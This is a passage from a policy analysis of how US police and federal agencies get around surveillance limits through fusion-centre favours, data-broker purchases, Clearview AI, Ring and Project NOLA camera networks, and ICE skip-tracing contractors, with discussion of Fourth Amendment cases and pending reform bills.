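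California law forbids police to share plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. In May 2026 San Francisco's police discovered that their plate data had been reaching such agencies through NCRIC, the same fusion centre that had supplied the face match. The minutes of the San Francisco Police Commission (2026) for 17 June record the police chief's account. NCRIC had permission to search the city's cameras because it is a Californian agency. Analysts from the Western States Information Network, a federally funded group that assists police across the western states, used NCRIC's access to run searches for federal and out-of-state agencies. The group said its analysts had not known about the law. San Francisco's police cut off both organizations' access.

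Mission Local (2026) saw a list that included the US Marshals, the Forest Service and the Idaho and Oregon state police, with reasons ranging from homicide to poaching. The police said the agencies they had identified did not include ICE or its parent department. Mission Local points out that ICE could still have obtained the information from one of those agencies, since the tax agency, which was also involved, agreed in 2025 to share data with ICE.

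San Francisco police counted 299 improper searches in about a year, or 0.005% of all searches of the network, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. That percentage isn't a leakage rate, because it divides by every search of the city's cameras, most of which were presumably lawful. A better denominator would be the number of outside searches that stopped when outsiders lost direct access. A lawsuit against Flock alleges that out-of-state agencies had earlier searched San Francisco's data more than 1.6 million times in seven months. If at least 1.6 million outside searches stopped, the 299 improper searches give a leakage rate below 0.0002.

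This estimate is probably far too low, because the police can count only the searches that left evidence of an outside request. In NCRIC's case, the evidence was log entries that mentioned the outside agencies. The San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury's *Is Our Flock of ALPR Cameras Properly Tended?* (2026) explains that Flock's logs record who ran a search but not who received the result, so a search run as a favour looks like an ordinary local one. If only one in a thousand of these searches left a trace, the true number would be 299,000 and the leakage rate would be as high as 0.19.

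The grand jury also notes that sharing permissions in Flock's software don't pass from one agency to the next. If San Francisco shares with NCRIC and NCRIC shares with a third agency, the third agency can't search San Francisco's cameras. That safeguard did not help here, because NCRIC let the outside analysts use its own access.

### Cancelled contracts and new state laws

Some places have stopped collecting licence-plate data. The grand jury lists Mountain View, Los Altos Hills, Santa Clara County and Santa Cruz as having given up plate readers, and the American Immigration Council reports that Lynnwood, Washington, ended its Flock contract. This is more thorough than a ban on face searches can be, because nobody can search plate records that a city never made, while Leander's police can search for a face without Austin's database. But the city's own detectives lose the records too, and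 San Francisco's police credit the cameras with helping to reduce crime.

Switching suppliers would not have the same effect. Tee Sannon of the ACLU of Washington told Axios that police using another company's system could still share their data (*Washington police data gaps let the feds in, report finds*). Private cameras also remain, such as the Flock cameras at 92 Lowe's hardware stores that Yakima's police had access to.

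Washington had no law specifically on plate readers until 30 March 2026, when the governor signed the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026). It addresses each of the three routes:

- Agencies can give direct access only to other state and local agencies in Washington that the law authorizes to use plate readers.
- Suppliers must set sharing with unauthorized agencies to off by default, and may not change an agency's sharing permissions without its knowledge or consent.
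- Anyone who deliberately searches the data for an unauthorized purpose commits a crime, and no agency may use plate readers for immigration enforcement.

People harmed by a violation can sue. Oregon passed its own law the next day, which lets residents sue companies that sell or misuse plate data (Nanguneri, 2026, *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers*).

Searches on another agency's behalf will be the hardest to police. Washington's agencies must now log who ran each search, its purpose and the case number, and keep those logs for two years. They must also record when data is exported or shared. But the law does not require them to record who asked for a search, so an officer who looks up a car for a federal agent and gives the answer by phone may leave only a log entry that looks routine. By December 2027, agencies must also begin reporting each year how often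 other government bodies accessed or received their data. Those reports should give better counts of direct sharing, but they will not include searches done as unrecorded favours.

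## Buying data and searches from private companies

An agency that cannot get a search as a favour may be able to buy one. American agencies pay companies for data, such as phone location records, and for finished searches, such as face matches. The constitutional limits on searches do not apply to companies unless they are acting for the government, so a company can collect and sell information that an agency would need a judge's permission to demand.

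### When the government needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), a search has included any government intrusion on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A judge may issue one only if there is *probable cause*, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence.

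In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. Under this *third-party doctrine*, police did not need a warrant to obtain someone's bank records or a list of the numbers they had dialled.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception. Police investigating robberies had ordered a wireless carrier to hand over seven days of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that this was a search. It reasoned that the records reveal almost everywhere a person goes, and that people don't really choose to share them, because a phone creates them whenever it is in use.

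In June 2026, the Supreme Court extended the exception in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police who had no suspect used a *geofence warrant*, which required Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the building. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users. The police narrowed the list to three, and Google gave them the names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that obtaining only two hours of data was not a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location service. The Court rejected both arguments, but left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

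In both cases police had compelled a company to hand over data. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) points out that neither ruling decided whether an agency may buy similar records from a willing seller. Agencies say they may. *End-Running Warrants* quotes an official statement that the government does not read *Carpenter* as requiring intelligence agencies to get a warrant before they buy or use commercially available data.

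The Electronic Communications Privacy Act, a federal statute, has a similar gap. It stops phone and internet companies from voluntarily giving most customer records to the government, but lets them give many of the same records to private businesses. The statute doesn't cover those businesses, so they can then sell the records to a government agency. *Legal Loopholes and Data for Dollars* (Shenkman, Franklin and colleagues, 2021) calls this a loophole.

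### From a weather app to an agency

Suppose someone installs a weather app and lets it use their phone's location. The app may contain an advertising company's code, which sends out the phone's coordinates, the time and an advertising identifier, a string of characters that marks the phone. A *data broker*, a company that collects and resells personal information, buys the record and adds it to billions of others. An agency that pays for access to the collection can draw a shape on a map to see which phones were inside it, much as the Virginia police did, or follow one phone over time. The records don't name the phone's owner, but a phone that spends every night at the same house probably belongs to someone who lives there.

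US Customs and Border Protection bought location data from a broker called Venntel, according to Criminal Legal News. *The Clocks Are Striking Thirteen*, a Texas Law Review note, reports that the agency has used broker data to detect the movements of undocumented immigrants. Venntel's parent company, Gravy Analytics, claimed to process more than 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion devices, according to a Federal Trade Commission complaint.

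In March 2026 Kash Patel, the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), confirmed that the bureau buys Americans' data. This Week in Security's *Lawmakers seek to close loophole* reported this as a return to buying location data, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026) reports only that Patel would not deny that this included location data.

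Purchases increased after *Carpenter*, and an article in Lawfare infers from the timing that the ruling probably encouraged them. That is plausible, but the market for app data was also growing in those years. Buchak and colleagues had the same difficulty separating causes when they studied shadow banks, which grew while regulation tightened and software improved. Comparing purchases of phone-location data with purchases of data that never required a warrant could help isolate the ruling's effect, but the figures may not exist. A working group for the Director of National Intelligence warned that nobody in the intelligence agencies knows exactly what they have bought or how they use it, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute.

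Police demand for location data appears to be high. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved location histories onto users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. Police who still want to know whose phone was near a crime scene might turn to a data broker. A broker couldn't fill every request, though, because it has records only from phones running apps that supply it with location data.

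### What AI adds to bulk data

Google's service recorded a phone's location about 720 times a day. At that rate, a million phones produce 720 million readings a day, and an analyst who read one every second without a break would need almost 23 years to read a single day's worth.

Ordinary database software could already list the phones that had visited a particular mosque, but someone still had to work out who owned each phone and what else the owner did. The Foundation for American Innovation expects AI systems to do this for whole populations, combining location, browsing and communication records into an account of each person's movements, associations and beliefs. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026) adds that such systems might also infer gun ownership, religion and medical information. Scott cites a *New York Times* report on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company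 Anthropic, according to which the Pentagon has already sought to use AI on commercial bulk data about Americans.

Cheaper analysis makes displacement harder to measure because one purchase can support millions of searches. Even a complete list of contracts would be a poor measure of D, the number of displaced uses. Cheaper analysis also weakens older rules. In 2015 Congress banned the bulk collection of Americans' data under the main foreign intelligence law, and Scott argues that buying data in bulk undermines that ban.

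### The argument for buying, and the replies

American agencies argue that they should be free to buy what anyone else can buy. An advertiser or a foreign government may be able to get the same location records, so a ban would handicap only them. The legal version of the argument is that the Fourth Amendment does not regulate open-market transactions. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), for instance, the Supreme Court held that a detective who bought magazines in a shop had not conducted a search or seizure. *Laundering Data* (Rahbar, 2022) examines and rejects this legal argument.

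Tokson (2024) replies that data can be on sale and still be private in practice. Hardly anyone looks at one person's movements in a broker's files, whereas any customer could have picked up the magazines. The shop was also selling its own goods, while a broker sells information about people who have no part in the sale. Tokson notes that an app's request for permission typically doesn't mention that other companies may buy the data.

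*Chatrie* strengthens this reply but doesn't settle the question. The majority denied that people who use their phones normally are sharing information "which then can be freely passed on to the government". An agency could answer that the ruling was about police demanding data, and that a sale involves no demand. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result for different reasons, treated the records as Chatrie's property, partly because Chatrie could edit, export and delete them, but few people have that much control over a broker's copy of their data.

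Buying data also saves agencies time, because they can search a purchased database immediately. The Foundation for American Innovation accepts that a warrant requirement would slow some investigations slightly, but replies that the Fourth Amendment already slows house searches and wiretaps in the same way. The comparison is strongest when there is a suspect. An agency looking for unknown smuggling routes may have no probable cause to show a judge, so a warrant requirement could end such searches altogether. Many supporters of a ban want that result, though agencies would consider it a serious loss.

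A search of purchased data is also likely to do more harm than the warranted search it replaces, because no judge has reviewed the reasons for it and a defendant may never learn that it happened. Buying therefore probably cancels out the benefit of the warrant rule at a leakage rate well below 1.

### Clearview AI and the opposite kind of displacement

Clearview AI, the company whose software Leander's police used for Austin, sells the search as well as the data. The software turns each face in its collection of web photographs into a list of numbers, called a *faceprint*. When an officer uploads a picture, the software calculates its faceprint, finds the closest ones in the database and returns those photographs with links to the source pages, which often give a name. Clearview had about 3 billion images when the *New York Times* revealed its work in January 2020, and has since advertised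 more than 50 billion. A police force's own database may consist mostly of arrest photographs, so buying access to Clearview lets the force search for people who have never been arrested.

Clearview's chief executive told the BBC that American police had run nearly a million searches with its software by 2023, though the figure came only from the company. Federal agencies have also used Clearview, and retailers were among its early users.

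Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, forbids private companies to collect a scan of someone's face without telling them and getting their written consent. It does not apply to state and local government agencies or to contractors working for them. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sued Clearview under BIPA in May 2020, and the settlement two years later treated its customers differently:

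| Customer | Access after the 2022 settlement |
|---|---|
| Most private companies and individuals, nationwide | None, permanently |
| State and local agencies in Illinois, including police | None for five years, until 2027 |
| Police in other states, and federal agencies | Still allowed |

Private customers are now restricted and most government agencies are not, which is the reverse of the warrant rules. A shop that wants to identify a suspected thief can't search Clearview itself, but it can give its camera footage to police who can. It might also try PimEyes, a face-search website open to the public.

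Nobody appears to have counted either kind of displacement, and the settlement may have prevented few searches. Clearview had told a court in May 2020, shortly before the lawsuit, that it was cancelling its private customers' accounts. The nationwide ban may therefore have mainly kept the company from reversing that decision.

The settlement also left the database in place. In March 2025, a federal judge approved a deal in a separate class action to give a 23% stake in Clearview to people whose faces it had collected. Their compensation would depend on the value of a company that sells mainly to government agencies.

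The FTC has made a similar distinction for location data. Its order against Gravy Analytics and Venntel, which became final in January 2025, bars them from selling records of visits to sensitive places such as clinics and churches, but makes exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

### The reform bills and Section 702

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would bar police and intelligence agencies from buying location data and some communications records. When its sponsors introduced it in 2021, they said it would also stop purchases from Clearview, because it covered data that a company had obtained by breaking a website's terms of service. The House of Representatives passed a version in 2024, but the Senate did not.

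Members of both parties introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act in March 2026. The bill would require federal agencies to get a warrant before buying Americans' data from brokers. Law enforcement would need a warrant for location data whether it compelled a company to provide the records, bought them or accepted them as a gift. This works as an anti-circumvention clause, since agencies could not avoid the rule by changing how they get the data. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that agencies could still accept other kinds of data without a warrant if companies volunteered it. A broker might then give an agency browsing records for free and charge it more for some other service.

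Reformers tried to pass these changes as part of the renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. POGO's *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now* explains that Congress can easily neglect a separate bill on data brokers, but leaders in both chambers badly wanted Section 702 renewed. The section let intelligence agencies require American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. This surveillance also collects messages between those foreigners and Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would require a warrant for these searches, except in emergencies and a few other cases.

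In April 2026 the House rejected both an 18-month renewal of Section 702 without reforms and a five-year renewal that POGO calls a "fake" reform. Congress then passed two short extensions. The House failed to pass another on 11 June, and the section expired the next day for the first time since Congress passed it in 2008. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had predicted this.

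Collection has continued anyway. A special court approved the programme for a year in March 2026, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that such orders stay in force until they expire. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) gives the expiry date as 17 March 2027. Agencies would then generally need a separate court order for each target. Two Senate committee chairmen have already urged the administration to look for other ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

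The FBI's searches of Section 702 data for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Congress wrote stricter approval procedures into law during that period, so part of the fall might count towards R, the uses that a rule removes. But the government doesn't appear to publish a count of searches in purchased data, so nobody outside it can check whether any of the searches moved there. Many of them probably couldn't have moved, because Section 702 data includes the content of messages, which location brokers don't have.

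*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that in November 2026 supporters of renewing Section 702 planned to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes office. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, favours renewal and warned that waiting would produce "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden, who opposes renewal without major reforms, told Sledge that real reform had never felt so close. More than 25 civil society groups asked Congress to keep the renewal out of the defence bill and to stop agencies buying data from brokers.

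At the start of December 2026, Congress had not renewed Section 702, and neither reform bill was law. Agencies don't need Section 702 to buy data, so they can continue even if Congress never renews it. If the March deadline passes and foreign intelligence becomes harder to collect, they may have more reason to buy.

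## Doorbell cameras and private camera networks

Police can sometimes get private data without paying for it. Many Americans own cameras that film the street outside their home or shop, and a detective can ask them for the recordings. In New Orleans, a private organization runs live face recognition on about 200 cameras and has told police where to find wanted people, although a city ordinance forbids the police from using face recognition for surveillance.

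### When a private search counts as the government's

The Fourth Amendment binds only the government. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), private individuals took a man's papers from his office and gave them to federal prosecutors. The Supreme Court let the prosecutors keep the papers because no official had taken part in the theft.

If that rule had no exceptions, police could avoid the amendment by asking someone else to search. Courts therefore sometimes treat a private person as the government's agent. They weigh all the circumstances, but three matter most:

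- *instigation*: whether officials asked for the search, encouraged it or knowingly let it happen;
- *control*: whether officials directed the search or took part in it;
- *purpose*: whether the person wanted mainly to help the police or had reasons of their own.

In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), officers asked a murder suspect's wife about his guns and clothes, and she brought them out. The Supreme Court held that she had not acted as the state's agent. In *United States v. Walther* (1981), a federal appeals court held that an airline employee had acted as a government agent when he opened a suspicious case in the hope of a reward from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which had paid him for earlier tips.

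The government can also be responsible for a search it merely encourages. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed but didn't require railway companies to test some workers for drugs. The Supreme Court treated the tests as the government's, partly because the rules removed legal obstacles to testing and showed that the government wanted the results. The Fourth Amendment is therefore more likely to apply when a city signs a contract for private surveillance than when its officers have an informal arrangement.

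Even if a camera owner is the government's agent, the Fourth Amendment applies only if the filming amounts to a search. Recording the pavement with one doorbell camera almost certainly doesn't, but following a person around a city with a network of cameras might. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against an aerial surveillance programme in Baltimore that let police retrace people's movements over several weeks. A private company flew the planes under a contract with the police.

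### What Ring's changes altered

Ring, which Amazon owns, sells doorbells and other home cameras that record video when they detect movement. It has changed how police can ask for that video several times:

| Date | Change | Effect on police access |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Ring closes the tool that let police ask for video in its Neighbors app | Police must contact owners themselves or go to the company with a legal order |
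| September 2025 | Community Requests opens, through the police technology company Axon | Police can again ask all the owners in an area at once |
| October 2025 | Ring and Flock Safety announce an integration | None, because it never launched |
| February 2026 | They cancel it | None; requests through Axon continue |

Camera owners kept the right to give video to the police throughout these changes. The 2024 closure mainly made it more work for police to ask, since a detective who could once reach a whole neighbourhood with one post now had to knock on doors. Police probably replaced some of the lost requests with visits, but there seems to be no public count of either.

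Under Community Requests, police publicly ask for help with an active investigation, and each owner can choose which videos to send or ignore the request. Ring (2026) says that every request is public and searchable, and that owners have complete control over what they share. But Amazon told a US senator in 2022 that it had given police Ring video 11 times that year without a warrant or the owner's consent, in cases it judged to be emergencies.

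The planned integration would have let police post Community Requests from the software of Flock, a plate-reader company. Police forces that use Flock but not Axon could then have asked for doorbell video, and officers could have kept it alongside their plate records. Ring said it cancelled the integration because the work would take more time and money than expected. It announced the cancellation days after one of its Super Bowl advertisements provoked a backlash over surveillance. The advertisement was for another Ring feature, which uses neighbours' cameras to look for lost dogs.

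Ring's best argument for Community Requests is the tool's use after the shooting at Brown University in December 2025. When police in Providence, Rhode Island, asked for help, seven residents sent 168 videos within hours. According to Ring, police used one of the videos to identify a new key witness, who helped them find the suspect's vehicle and solve the case. Ring's account doesn't show that police would have missed the witness without the tool, since they could have asked the same seven households in person. But saving even a few hours could matter a great deal while a gunman is at large.

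Community Requests would probably pass the private-search test easily. Owners bought their cameras for their own reasons and made the recordings before anyone asked for them, so handing over a clip is much like what the wife did in *Coolidge*. The result might differ if police asked an owner to point a camera at a neighbour's door and leave it there.

A few clips of a past event also give police much less than a live feed does. *Flock is catching flak* (Anderson, 2026) reports that some experts worry more about the software that police "real-time crime centers" use to pool surveillance data from many sources.

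### Familiar Faces

In December 2025 Ring began offering American customers Familiar Faces, which recognizes regular visitors. An owner who chooses to use it labels a face once, and the camera then sends alerts with that person's name. The software has to analyse a face to determine whether it is familiar, so it also processes the faces of couriers, children and anyone else who comes into view, none of whom have chosen this.

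Several people sued Amazon and Ring over the Familiar Faces feature in 2026. According to *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (Kimery, 2026), the companies mainly argue that the plaintiffs have not shown that the software processed their faces, and that broader state laws cannot support biometric claims that legislators never authorized. The first argument is hard for plaintiffs to answer, because a visitor cannot tell from the pavement whether a doorbell has the feature switched on.

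The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported before the launch that Amazon would not offer Familiar Faces in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon. The Illinois exclusion is plausible because BIPA, the state's biometric privacy law, requires written consent, which a doorbell can hardly get from a passer-by. The companies' second argument also makes most sense for states without such a law. If the report is right, a rule on companies has kept the feature off doorbells across Illinois without anyone having to check individual households.

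Elsewhere, the feature gives households a limited form of face recognition, even in cities that bar their police from using it. As Ring sells it, the feature doesn't let a detective with a photograph search everyone's labelled faces. But an owner who gets an alert with a name can pass that name to the police, and it would look to them like any other tip from a neighbour.

### How Project NOLA finds people

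Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded the nonprofit Project NOLA in New Orleans in 2009. Its network has about 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses and churches. Hosts pay at least $20 a month, according to Current Affairs' *"AI-Powered" Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*. By 2015, Lagarde had an informal relationship with the police. He would hear about a shooting on the police radio, look for a suspect on the nearest camera and phone the dispatchers.

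Lagarde says he added live face recognition in 2022 because there was too much video for people to watch. NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) reports that about 200 of the cameras compare each passing face with "hot lists" of roughly 250 people, and a computer voice alerts staff to each match. There are hundreds of matches on busy days. Some of the people listed are wanted by federal, state or local agencies, but Lagarde has added others on his own initiative because he believes they are involved in serious crime.

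Until April 2025 the system also sent matches to an app on some officers' phones. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the officers would quickly research the person, go to the location and try to make an arrest. They couldn't search the cameras for a face or edit the watch list themselves.

The network keeps recordings for 30 days, and staff can also search them for every appearance of a person by entering that person's picture, according to Stanley (2026) in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*. Stanley works for the ACLU, which opposes the programme. One officer wrote in an email about a suspect already in custody, "I would like to get him on video prior to the robbery".

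### A rule written for police searches

New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in 2020 and partly lifted the ban in 2022. Under the 2022 ordinance, only officers investigating certain violent crimes may send a still image to the state's fusion centre, where trained examiners look for a match. The ordinance forbids using face recognition as a "surveillance tool". An earlier draft also required a judge's approval for each request, but the council removed that requirement after judges objected, according to The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

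The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* identifies the weakness in these rules, which is that they assume the police do the searching. When Project NOLA sends an alert, no officer has submitted an image to the fusion centre, and no examiner there has checked the match.

The official route was slow and seldom worked. A federal audit quoted in ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* found that officers made 19 requests in 2023 and only one produced a useful match. Some investigators told the auditors they were reluctant to ask again. Meanwhile, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation*, Project NOLA's alerts contributed to at least 34 arrests from 2023 onwards, and the police reported none of them to the council, although the ordinance required it.

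Not all of those arrests should be counted as displacement. The fusion centre identifies unknown faces, while the cameras mostly find people whose names are already known, so most alerts probably didn't replace an official request. The ordinance also didn't create the network, which is far older. To calculate a leakage rate, an analyst would need to know how much live face recognition the police would have run themselves if the city had allowed it. The rate might be close to 1 if they would have built a similar system, because Project NOLA would then have replaced much of what the ordinance prevented. If they would never have built one, the ordinance prevented little and the rate is almost meaningless.

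An outside search may also do more harm here than an official one. Matthew Wollenweber, a security engineer who obtained thousands of pages of police records, told Stanley that Project NOLA's users shared passwords and that it put videos of suspects in online folders open to the public. He also said staff had added people to the hot list after finding them among a suspected gang member's social media contacts. Wollenweber is a critic, but the ordinance's trained examiners and supervisors were supposed to control the kinds of practices he describes.

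### The pause and the November emails

Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent, suspended the alerts in April 2025 because they might violate the ordinance. The *Washington Post* revealed the programme the next month. A police spokesperson told the newspaper that the department "does not own, rely on, manage, or condone" its officers' use of the network's AI systems.

The pause seems to have had some effect. Project NOLA said that police requests for video fell by nearly 80% after May and that supervisors had reportedly threatened to discipline officers who used the system, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans crime camera network limits police over video release policy*. But that figure covers all video requests, most of which may have had nothing to do with face recognition.

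Stanley reports that emails from November 2025 show officers still sending photographs to Lagarde so that he could locate suspects with face recognition software. Wollenweber filed a complaint, but the police department dismissed it, saying that a request to Project NOLA was not a "use" of face recognition. Stanley calls this ludicrous. The department's reading of "use" has some logic, since Lagarde operates the software, but it would let an officer avoid every safeguard in the ordinance by sending an email, which the council can hardly have intended.

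New Orleans officials had taken a similar position before, when they refused an ACLU records request by saying that the city's police didn't use face recognition. The ACLU later obtained nearly 50 pages of emails in which officers asked the state police to run face searches for them, according to The Lens' *City releases dozens of pages of emails*.

In another of the November emails, sent on the 5th, Lagarde told a detective that he had "reactivated your account". This may refer to the department's live view of Project NOLA's cameras rather than to the face alerts. Project NOLA had cut off the live view in September, after a television company obtained video of a homicide scene, and restored it after Lagarde met Kirkpatrick on 4 November. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reports that the face alerts stayed off.

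Even a complete pause would have applied only to the city's police. Lagarde told French that the US Marshals, the DEA and a state police unit that patrols New Orleans still received automatic alerts (*New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech*, 2025). In December 2025 he told NPR that Project NOLA keeps track of the people the city's police are looking for and sends "unsolicited" tips when one of those people appears on camera. As with San Francisco's bulletins, officers can receive the result of a face search without asking for one.

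### A neighbour at the window

The city's district attorney, Jason Williams, compared Lagarde to a resident who looks out of the window, sees a crime and calls the police. The comparison fits what Lagarde did in 2015 well, but it fits less well for software that checks every passer-by on 200 cameras against a list and can reconstruct a month of someone's movements, because no neighbour could do that.

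Lagarde's independence helps the police under the private-search test. He built the network himself, decides who is on the hot lists and has no contract with the city. But his main purpose is to help catch criminals, officers have acted on his alerts, and the police gave him permission to put cameras on city property. An officer who emails him a photograph and asks where the person has been is instigating that search, so a court might well treat it as the government's, even if it treated an unprompted tip as private.

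The Institute for Justice (2025), a libertarian law firm, argues that using technology to record and analyse a person's movements is a search that requires a warrant. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* support that argument, but both concerned phone records that police forced a company to hand over. No court appears to have decided whether Project NOLA acts for the police. To raise that question, a defendant would first have to learn that the cameras contributed to the arrest, and Stanley reports that the people arrested were not told.

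Supporters of the network say it has contributed to a pronounced drop in crime. Violent crime was also falling in many other American cities in those years, so the drop alone is weak evidence that the network helped. An evaluator could compare crime in the French Quarter and two nearby districts, where most of the face-recognition cameras are, with crime in similar areas that have only ordinary cameras.

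Individual cases are more persuasive. The Metropolitan Crime Commission's *Face Value* says that the system spotted two men in the French Quarter within minutes of the alert about a ten-man jail escape in May 2025, and that police soon caught both. Kirkpatrick said only that face recognition had identified one of the ten. The case is good evidence that the technology can find a fugitive. Because the escape happened after Kirkpatrick had suspended the system's alerts, it is also good evidence that the pause had exceptions or that another agency passed the information on.

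### Who can stop the sharing

Ring and Project NOLA both describe their systems as voluntary, but a camera owner agrees to quite different things in each:

| | Ring's Community Requests | Project NOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The owner decides about each request | The host agrees to join the network, and Lagarde decides what police receive |
| Logging | Ring posts every request publicly | Lagarde says he gets a case number for each face search that police request |
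| Public records | Anyone can look up the requests | The network is outside many public-records rules, so outsiders depend on what the police release |
| Who can stop it | The owner, Ring or the police | A host for one camera, Lagarde for the whole network, the police for their own officers |

Lagarde argues that his system is more accountable than a government one because hosts who lose trust in it can unplug their cameras. But a bar owner who likes the cameras has little reason to object on behalf of people walking past, and may never learn whom the software was looking for. The police also reveal little. In The Lens' *NOPD is using images of you from more than 5,000 cameras* (2025), Wollenweber writes that the department responded to his requests by claiming to have no records of using face recognition, even when he asked about cases that Project NOLA had publicized.

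Lagarde has told French that he alone has direct access to the data, so everyone else's access depends on him. When he cut off the police's live view in September 2025, the whole department lost it. He also says he would refuse to run searches for immigration agents, and gives this as a reason to keep the system out of city control. A new state law makes it a crime for local officials to refuse such requests, so a police-run system might offer less protection. The ACLU of Louisiana replies that immigration agents could subpoena Project NOLA's data anyway.

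The New Orleans Police Department has drafted stricter rules. Its undated policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, would require officers to log every request for face recognition as well as every use, including information from "any outside entity". It would also allow access only for the department's trained investigators and organizations with a written agreement, which Project NOLA doesn't have. Under these rules, it would no longer matter whether an emailed photograph counts as "use". There is no sign that the department has adopted them.

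The city council has not settled the matter either. In 2025 two members proposed an ordinance that would have allowed live face recognition for 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching, through a contractor or a police-run system. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that one of the two withdrew it in August, citing a need for further study. The council could instead have closed the gap with wording that covers receiving results, but it hasn't. In August 2026 it voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on the police's drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). Those reports cover only drones, so they won't show how the police use Project NOLA.

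## Government work done by contractors

Unlike Project NOLA, many companies work for agencies under contract, doing jobs that the agencies' own staff could do. This is called *delegation*. The agency is still bound by its rules, but the people, software and records involved are in a private company. Some legal duties pass to the company with the work, while others stay with the agency.

### Private firms that look for immigrants

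In October 2025 ICE, the federal deportation agency, asked companies whether they could find people for it, which debt collectors call *skip tracing*. An investigator searches public records, commercial databases and social media for someone's current address, and may then visit it.

The Intercept's *ICE Request for Information With Bounties For Successfully Locating Immigrants* (2025) contains ICE's draft terms for hiring firms to locate immigrants. ICE would supply a file on each person, and the firm would search with "all technology systems available", choosing the technology itself, before sending anyone to look. The firm would then send ICE photographs and documents confirming where the person lived or worked. The draft suggested bonuses for confirming an address on the first attempt, reporting within 48 hours or finishing at least 90% of a caseload.

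The formal solicitation followed on 10 November. It covered about 1.5 million cases, with roughly 50,000 a month for each firm, according to HigherGov's *Skip Tracing Services* (2025). Nine days later, ICE capped each firm's earnings at $281.25 million and deleted a passage that would have let firms' staff with security clearances use its databases. The firms work from exported case files instead, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE proposes private "bounty hunters" to locate, track, and serve documents*. The deletion stops staff from browsing government databases, but it also removed the clearance requirement for people who may handle thousands of files.

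The Intercept (2025) found that ICE had hired ten firms by late December, including a private prison company and some that had worked for spy agencies. Scripps News reported that the president of another firm, Fraud Inc., runs it from an apartment in Texas and aims to find as many undocumented immigrants as possible to earn the bonuses. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that skip tracers' tools increasingly include AI.

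ICE placed another $57.1 million of orders with 14 firms in August 2026. Each order was almost exactly three times the firm's first (Isenberg, 2026, *ICE triples its orders to the private firms hunting immigrants*). One firm's order rose from $767,468.75 to $2,302,406.25. ICE was presumably satisfied with the work, but it doesn't appear to have published how many addresses the firms confirmed, how many were wrong or how many arrests followed.

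ICE's use of contractors may not be displacement. There is no sign that ICE hired the firms to escape a rule, and 1.5 million cases would overwhelm most agencies' staff. If the rules on ICE's own use of AI did not prevent any searches, a leakage rate cannot be calculated. But a search by a firm may do more harm than the same search by ICE if some safeguards apply only to ICE.

### Who answers for the records

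The Privacy Act of 1974 regulates *systems of records*, collections from which a federal agency retrieves information about people by name or number. It limits who may see the records and generally lets people see and correct their own, though law enforcement agencies can exempt many of their records. If an agency hires a company to operate such a system "to accomplish an agency function", the agency must apply the Act's requirements to that system. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *24.102 General* extends this to contracts for designing or developing such a system.

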